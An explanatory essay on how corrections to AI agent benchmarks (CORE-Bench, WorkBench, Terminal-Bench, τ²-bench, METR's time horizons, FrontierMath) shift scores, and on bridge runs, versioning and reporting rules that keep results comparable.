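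NAEP now usually runs a bridge study when its procedures change. Haertel explains that testers run the old and new procedures at the same time, usually with a smaller sample for the old one. If the effect of the change is small enough, they continue the trend as before; otherwise, they can often adjust the new scores by the estimated effect. In 2004, according to NAEP, about 14,000 pupils per subject took the old version of its long-term tests, while 24,000 took the new reading test and 22,000 the new mathematics test. The results differed by a few points.

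Evaluators can make a paired comparison by running the same agent on both versions of a benchmark, provided it starts each trial from a clean state. NAEP needs separate samples because a pupil who has taken one version of a test may remember the questions. Evaluators can also follow NAEP in using a smaller sample, by running the old version on a random selection of tasks.

### CORE-Bench

In the CORE-Bench case, the model stayed the same while the scaffold and the grading changed. The same table works for these two parts. Claude Opus 4.5 first ran in CORE-Agent, the benchmark's standard scaffold. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then ran it in Claude Code and reported errors in the grading, and the maintainers checked his findings. HAL's leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives these scores:

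| | Automated grading | With manual corrections |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 42.2% | Not published |
| Claude Code | 77.8% | 95.5% |

Changing the scaffold to Claude Code added 35.6 points under automated grading, and the corrections then added another 17.7. These gains can be separated using the score for Claude Code before the corrections, which Anthropic's short account of the case leaves out.

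Some of the grading errors came from a reasonable rule for accepting answers. The maintainers had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval around their results. With three runs, the standard formula puts the limits about five standard deviations either side of the average. When all three runs gave the same number, the standard deviation was zero, so the interval had no width and the grader rejected even tiny rounding differences. Other tasks had ambiguous instructions, and the grader had failed answers based on valid readings of them.

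Nobody has published a score for CORE-Agent with the corrections, but the other figures limit what it could be. The percentages correspond to 19 and 35 passes on 45 tasks. The maintainers say they re-graded eight tasks as correct and removed one whose data was no longer online. If none of the eight corrections helped CORE-Agent, its corrected score would be 19 of 44, or 43.2%. If all eight did, it would be 27 of 44, or 61.4%. The scaffold effect under corrected grading is therefore between 34 and 52 points, so the scaffold explains most of the rise in either order. These limits assume that CORE-Agent had failed the removed task and that the corrections would affect only the same eight tasks. HAL offers the records of both runs for download, so someone could probably find the actual score by re-grading CORE-Agent's stored answers.

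The published task counts are inconsistent by one task. Claude Code passed 35 of 45 tasks and failed 10, but eight tasks were re-graded, one was removed, and *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* lists two remaining failures, which makes 11. The final score of 95.5% matches 42 passes on 44 tasks, which is seven more passes than before, although eight were re-graded. One of those eight may already have passed, or the removed task may have been recorded as a pass. The discrepancy is about 2 points, so it does not affect the conclusion about the scaffold.

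The maintainers describe the corrections as only turning failures into passes, so any wrong answers that automated grading had passed would still be counted in the 95.5%.

The scaffold effect for Opus 4.5 does not carry over to other Claude models. These scores all use the automated grading:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 |
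| Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% | +13.3 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% | +17.8 |
| Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 |

Each score comes from a single run. The two Sonnet models ran at high reasoning effort with CORE-Agent, but the leaderboard lists no effort level for Claude Code, so effort may explain part of the difference between each model's scores with the two.

The split can depend heavily on whether the scaffold or the model is changed first, as it does for the two Opus models. Going from Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent to Opus 4.5 in Claude Code raises the score by 26.7 points. Changing the scaffold first attributes −8.9 points to the scaffold and +35.6 to the model, and changing the model first swaps these numbers. The interaction is 44.4 points, larger than the total change. Neither split is more correct than the other, and it is more accurate to say that Opus 4.5 did much better than Opus 4.1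 in Claude Code and no better in CORE-Agent.

Chance is unlikely to explain an interaction of that size. If these agents vary from run to run about as much as the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, a score on 45 tasks would have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the interaction would have a standard error of about 10. Each 8.9-point difference is four tasks and could easily be due to chance.

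The maintainers are unsure why Claude Code helped Opus 4.5 so much. They suggest that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have held back a stronger one. Another HAL page, *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, lists a score of 33.3% for the model in a third scaffold, Generalist, but this result does not show which explanation is right. Removing the detailed instructions from CORE-Agent and rerunning Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 would test the second explanation.

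### WorkBench

WorkBench tests agents on 690 office tasks, such as sending email and booking meetings, and grades the final state of five databases. In Styles and Miller (2026), in *WorkBench Revisited*, two of the benchmark's creators corrected it and tested 24 models released between 2023 and 2026. The best agent in 2024, built on GPT-4, had completed 43% of tasks, and Claude Fable 5 now completes 97.7%. They also ran GPT-4 again on both versions of the benchmark, which splits the rise of about 55 points into three steps:

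| Step | Scores | Gain in points | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as published in 2024, then run again on the old benchmark | 43% to 49% | 6 | Scaffold, model version, service, chance |
| GPT-4 on the old benchmark, then on the corrected one | 49% to 57% | 8 | Corrections, clearer tool descriptions, chance |
| GPT-4, then Claude Fable 5, on the corrected benchmark | 57% to 97.7% | 41 | Better model, exposure to the tasks in training, perhaps the scaffold |

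The corrections cannot explain the first 6 points, because both scores come from the old benchmark. A change of scaffold may explain them. The 2024 scaffold extracted tool requests from the model's free text, and badly formatted requests were a leading cause of failure. The newer scaffold uses the structured tool calls that model providers now support, which removes those failures. Styles and Miller write that they ran GPT-4 "the same way" on both versions, but they do not specify which scaffold they used. If they used the new one, the scaffold's effect is in the first step. Otherwise, it is in the last step, because Fable 5 ran in the new scaffold.

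The next 8 points come from a bridge run of GPT-4. A re-grade would not have been enough, because the corrections changed instructions and tools as well as the grader. For example, some tasks displayed "more than" when the answer key was for "less than". Others asked the agent to find the person with the fewest tasks, although the search tool returned only five results at a time. In 56 chart tasks, the error was only in the grader, which rejected a correct chart if its file name contained a different end date.

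Styles and Miller attribute the 8-point gain to a fairer benchmark. This is probably right for most of the gain, but they also rewrote the tool descriptions to list allowed values and limits on results. Clearer descriptions can help an agent on tasks that were already fair, and the task counts are consistent with such an effect. The gain is about 55 tasks, and the researchers estimate that the corrections affected at most 90 to 95. GPT-4 would have had to gain on well over half of these to produce the whole gain, although it passes only 57% of tasks overall.

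The remaining 41 points come from replacing GPT-4 with Fable 5 on the corrected benchmark. This is the best available estimate of the model effect, but it may overstate the gain in ability because the tasks and answers have been on GitHub since 2024 and there is no unpublished set for comparison. Styles and Miller therefore call the results over time an upper limit on real progress.

The corrected tasks offer a partial check on memorisation. The paper reports 56 tasks whose wording or answer changed. Fable 5 failed only 16 tasks overall, so it must have passed at least 40 of these 56. A model that repeated the old answers would fail wherever the answer had changed. However, the paper does not report how many of the 56 have new answers, and a model could have learned the general form of the tasks, since the creators generated ten from each template.

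Fable 5 has no published score on the old benchmark, so the interaction is unknown. If the corrections affected 95 tasks and changed nothing elsewhere, Fable 5 would have passed at least 579 of the 690 old tasks, or 84%. If the corrections could only raise its score, its old score would have been at most 97.7%. Under both assumptions, the model effect on the old benchmark is between 35 and 49 points, a range that includes the 41 points measured on the new one.

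Completion on the corrected benchmark rose from 57% to 97.7%, a factor of 1.7. Styles and Miller write that it has roughly doubled since 2024, but the factor reaches two only if the starting point is one of GPT-4's scores on the old version.

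## Publishing a repair so that scores stay comparable

The corrected WorkBench has the same name and number of tasks as the original, so it is easy to compare a 2024 score with a 2026 score and call the difference progress. Styles and Miller warn that the two are not directly comparable. Any maintainer who finds errors in a benchmark faces the same problem, because correcting them makes new scores more accurate but no longer directly comparable with old ones.

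### Freezing, repairing or keeping both

The main reason to freeze a benchmark is that many older models will never be run on a new version. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, it produced new estimates for only 14 of 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, and some would have needed major scaffold changes. Freezing also stops maintainers from adjusting a benchmark until the results look right, which is why Shahidi and colleagues keep their grader fixed.

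But a frozen benchmark becomes less accurate as agents improve, because false failures make up more of the recorded failures. Someone choosing between two current agents has little use for scores from 2024 and is better served by a repaired benchmark. Freezing can also leave known errors in the published results. HAL's code repository was archived in July 2026, and Liu observes that corrections to such projects tend to appear as notes beside unchanged numbers.

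Some maintainers keep both versions. METR shows its old and new estimates on one page, Epoch AI still offers the uncorrected version of its mathematics benchmark, and τ²-bench puts results from releases 1.x and 2.0 on separate tabs with a warning not to compare them. Storing old results takes little work, but producing new results on an old version requires a second set of trials for every agent and someone to keep the old environment working. Keeping both versions live also lets developers quote whichever score is higher. A sensible compromise is to keep the old results visible and labelled, and to do bridge runs with only a few agents.

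### Terminal-Bench 4.0

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench now number each release x.y.z according to the work it creates for evaluators.

| Number that goes up | What evaluators have to do | Typical changes |
|---|---|---|
| x | Re-run the agents | New tasks, reworded instructions, different data, tools or resource limits |
| y | Re-grade stored trials | Corrected tests, closed loopholes, an adjusted model judge |
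| z | Nothing, because old scores still count | Documentation, fixes to an unreliable reference solution, fixed package versions |

The latest update changed the resources agents get, so the maintainers moved the benchmark from version 3.0 to 4.0 rather than 3.1. They recalibrated the memory and processor limits. They also set a new eight-hour time limit on every task, so no score from version 3.0 carries over.

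The maintainers also fixed 19 tasks by changing instructions, environments and graders. If they had corrected only graders, the release would have been 3.1, and evaluators could have re-graded their stored trials. Rewording even one instruction raises the first number, so the version number shows the most work that any task requires, but not how many tasks require it. To count those tasks, evaluators have to read each task's changelog.

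The maintainers removed eight tasks: two because models refused them, two because their solutions were public, two because of unresolved quality or compatibility problems, and two because they were *saturated*. A task is saturated when every model class in the latest generation of every family solves it in all five trials. Such a task no longer separates current models, but it still adds to their scores.

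Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, including two saturated ones. Without those two, it has passed 58 of 98, and its score falls from 60% to 59.2% although its work is exactly the same. In general, if an agent with score p passed all r of the tasks that maintainers remove from a set of N, its score falls by

(1 − p) × r/(N − r).

An older agent that had failed both saturated tasks would gain from their removal. If it passed 30 of the 100 tasks, its score would rise from 30% to 30 of 98, or 30.6%. Removing tasks that agents refuse or cannot complete also raises scores. If the first agent had passed the two saturated tasks and the two with public solutions, but failed the other four, removing all eight would leave it with 56 of 92, or 60.9%, close to its original 60%.

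The effect can be large over several releases. The maintainers plan to keep removing and adding tasks and are looking for harder ones, so the best scores could stay near 60% for years while agents improve a great deal. Only bridge runs between successive versions would show the improvement.

Pinning package versions counts as a z change, so old scores stand. This is safe if the maintainers pin the versions that earlier trials used, but choosing newer ones changes the environment. When Ding and colleagues re-ran stored evaluations, rebuilding the containers alone changed 0.8% of verdicts.

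### Three re-grades of τ²-bench

A version number can signal that evaluators need to re-grade, but they may not learn of it, or the re-grade may fail. τ²-bench offers re-grading as the way to keep old trials comparable under new grading code. Liu examined three cases.

| Tasks | What users were told | What happened to the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | Scores are not comparable across the release | They moved only upward, but the ranking changed |
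| Airline | A list of fixed tasks, with no warning about comparability | 77 of 800 verdicts changed, in both directions |
| Telecom | A warning for each failed call during the re-grade | Four scores fell by 59 to 82 points |

The maintainers released the banking correction in version 1.0.1. In the changelog, they said that the grading fixes would only raise scores, except that one corrected reference value could turn a pass into a failure. Liu re-graded five of the leaderboard's files and found that no pass had become a failure. Liu also changed the grading code and the task data separately, and all of the score changes came from the code. Gemini 3 Flash still rose from ninth place among 17 submissions to a tie for fifth, and a rise like that can lower another agent's rank even when no score falls. The maintainers published the leaderboard before and after the change, so anyone can see which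 agents moved.

Release 1.0.0 introduced the new airline criteria without changing the database or the airline's policy. In Liu's re-grade, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places, but no score moved by more than 7 points, which could look like ordinary variation. A table that mixed scores from re-graded and untouched files would therefore look normal.

According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, the maintainers branded that release, version 1.0.0, as τ³-bench. τ²-bench's lead author, Victor Barres, dates τ³-bench to 18 March 2026 on his website and mentions task fixes from the community. Airline scores need the release number beside them, because a reader who sees only "τ²-bench" may not know which criteria produced them.

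The telecom scores collapsed because the re-grading command misread the files and left out the customer's tools. The command kept going because release 1.0.1 had made replays more lenient, so that evaluators could still grade old files after a tool had changed. A fall from 0.99 to 0.17 is easy to doubt, but if the missing tools had affected only a few trials, the fall might have been no larger than the airline changes, and nobody would have had much reason to check. Liu recommends that a re-grade stop with an error once too many of the replayed tool responses differ from the originals. A contributor has proposed code that adds such a threshold as an option, as well as a fix for the misreading, but both were still open in early November 2026.

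Third-party versions of a benchmark also need labels. Inspect Evals, a collection of tests that run in the Inspect software, includes the banking tasks but uses a different default method for looking up information than the official version. Its documentation warns that the results are not directly comparable with the official leaderboard.

### METR's two revisions

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a revision of its estimates of the task length at which models succeed half the time. The revision added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. METR also moved from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to Inspect.

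METR's horizon estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, an older model, and rose by 55% and 11% for the newer GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These changes make progress look faster. METR's estimate of the horizon's doubling time, based on models released since 2023, fell from 165 days to 131. The two trends use slightly different sets of models, and most of the new horizon estimates lie within the old uncertainty intervals. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

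METR also ran three models on both sets of tasks in both kinds of software. For OpenAI's o3, the horizons in minutes were:

| | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 | 78 |
| New tasks | 116 | 119 |

If we change the tasks first, the new tasks add 22 minutes to o3's horizon and the new software adds 3. If we change the software first, the new software subtracts 16 minutes and the new tasks add 41. METR concludes that the software explains a relatively small share of the changes, but for o3 that depends on which change we make first. Each horizon is very uncertain (the interval for the 94-minute horizon runs from 49 to 171), though a paired test on the old tasks found that o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all four combinations of tasks and software gave horizons between 56 and 59 minutes, so neither change had much effect.

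In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in the calculation itself, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR fits a curve for each model in which the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))).

Here h is the time horizon, and β determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR explains that the fitting procedure penalized β², which made every curve too shallow. This raised the horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak models. Strong models' horizons probably rose because these models pass most of the tasks, so their curves reach 50% near the long end of the task set, where few tasks constrain the fit. Flattening such a curve moves the 50% point further out. Removing the penalty therefore lowered recent horizons more than older ones.

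METR could make this correction without re-running or re-grading anything. Terminal-Bench's scheme has no obvious number for such a repair, because it invalidates the published scores but not the stored verdicts. METR kept the name Time Horizon 1.1, so the same model can have two published values under one label. If a reader compared an older model's horizon from a page saved in February with a newer model's from April, the ratio between them could be up to 20% too low. METR lists the correction in a dated log of updates, but this helps only readers who know when each value was published.

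### FrontierMath before and after

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that models answer using a tool that runs code. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The notice gave readers a month's warning that the scores would change. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the new version of 12 June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 42% of the original 350.

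We need models with scores on both versions to measure the effect of the corrections. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports Epoch AI's statement that it had added new scores for a selection of notable models, and that scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar. We would expect this if the old answer key had rejected many correct answers from every model.

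Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's score on the hardest problems, called Tier 4, rose from about 35% to 72.5%, and attributes most of the rise to the corrections. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the two figures come from different times and partly from secondary leaderboards.

Tier 4 began with 50 problems, of which Epoch AI removed seven and corrected 12. Two of the remaining problems are public, and Epoch AI's main scores leave them out. If the old scores left out the same two, GPT-5.5's old score of 35% is about 17 passes on 48 problems. Even if GPT-5.5 still passed those 17 and also solved every corrected problem, it would have 29 passes on 41, or 71%. The corrections can therefore explain almost the whole rise only if nearly all of them turned a GPT-5.5 failure into a pass. It seems more likely that different settings or chance contributed.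 To find out, someone would have to run GPT-5.5 on both versions with the same settings and publish the result for each problem.

### The rule that turns trials into a score

Scores can also differ without any repair, because evaluators turn the same trials into scores in different ways. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) calls the method an evaluator uses a *reporting rule*. It includes which grader to use, how to treat missing trials and how to calculate the score. Masters, Liu and Albrecht took stored results from several benchmarks and changed only the rule.

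| Benchmark | Rules compared | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, science questions | Different ways to run the test or extract the answer | 1.0 point |
| BrowseComp, web research | Fixed rules or a model judge | 4.2 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | Missing patches count as failures or are left out | The gap between two agents is 15.6 or 13.3 points |
| τ-bench | Compare the final database or the agent's actions | 16.9 points |
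| MLE-Bench, machine-learning contests | Beat the median entrant or win a gold medal | 34.2% or 13.3% |

In the SWE-bench comparison, both agents used GPT-4o, but one left 50 of the 500 tasks without a patch and the other left four. Counting missing patches as failures therefore lowered the first agent's score much more. On τ-bench, changing the grader reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

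Masters and colleagues argue that reporting rules matter more as tests become more complex. The pattern fits their argument, but the two largest effects come from rules that measure different things. Winning a gold medal is harder than beating the median, so the lower score on MLE-Bench does not indicate a fault. On τ-bench, a grader that checks the agent's actions can fail an agent that reached the right result by another route. The reversal is still a good reason to state the rule beside the ranking, since readers otherwise cannot know what the ranking measures.

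Their proposed remedy, the *rollout card*, packages the record of each trial with the rules that produced the published scores and a *drops manifest*, which lists what each score leaves out, such as excluded trials. This information is usually hard to find. In their audit of 50 code repositories, they counted 31 cases where the software dropped failed runs without reporting how many, and 11 where it silently absorbed failures into the score. A rollout card doesn't prevent anyone from choosing a scoring rule that makes the results look better. It also preserves any errors in the record, such as the grader's actions in HAL's archives.

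### What to publish, and what to infer when it is missing

A maintainer who repairs a benchmark should publish the following items with the new scores. Most of them come from Liu's recommendations. The right-hand column is for readers who don't have these items.

| What to publish | What a reader can infer without it |
|---|---|
| Versions of the grader, the task files and the score calculation | Two scores from different dates may come from different instruments |
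| The graded fraction | The score may be too low if ungraded trials count as failures, or too high if they are left out |
| Changed verdicts for each task, in both directions | A small change in the total could hide many changed verdicts |
| Bridge runs | The model and the repair may both have contributed, in unknown shares |
| A file of corrections inside the archived data | Any copy of the data may still contain known errors |

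These items are useful only if somebody has kept the agents' work. Shahidi and colleagues wanted to test deliberately broken graders but had not stored the agents' original patches. They had to run models again instead, on new tasks and with a newer model at the top.

The file of corrections should list each known error, the records it affects and how to correct them. HAL's cost figures illustrate why this file belongs with the data. Liu found that HAL had counted some model calls twice, which exactly doubled the reported usage in 70 of 134 runs and left 46 unaffected. One row of the leaderboard gives $149.98 for a run that cost $74.99. HAL's website now has a notice about the error, but someone who downloaded the data earlier, or copied the price into a paper, would not see it. Users also need to know which runs to correct, because halving every cost would introduce errors in the unaffected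 runs.

Without bridge runs, a reader can sometimes still calculate the most that a repair could have changed a score. If maintainers changed a share f of the tasks and removed none, an unchanged agent's score can move by at most f, apart from chance. The new airline criteria in τ²-bench affected 14 of 50 tasks, so they could move a score by at most 28 points. If an agent's score rose by 35 points across that release, at least 7 points came from something else. For FrontierMath, where corrections and removals affected 42% of the problems, the limit is too high to help much. The calculation does not apply if the repair changed something that every task shares, such as the time limit in Terminal-Bench or the tool descriptions in WorkBench.

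Knowing the direction of a repair can also help readers compare scores. If a correction only turns failures into passes, as the banking correction did in the files that Liu re-graded, an old score is a lower limit on what the same trials would score now. A new agent that scores below an old agent's uncorrected result would still be behind after the old trials were re-graded. If the new agent scores higher, readers cannot tell which is ahead until someone re-grades the old trials.
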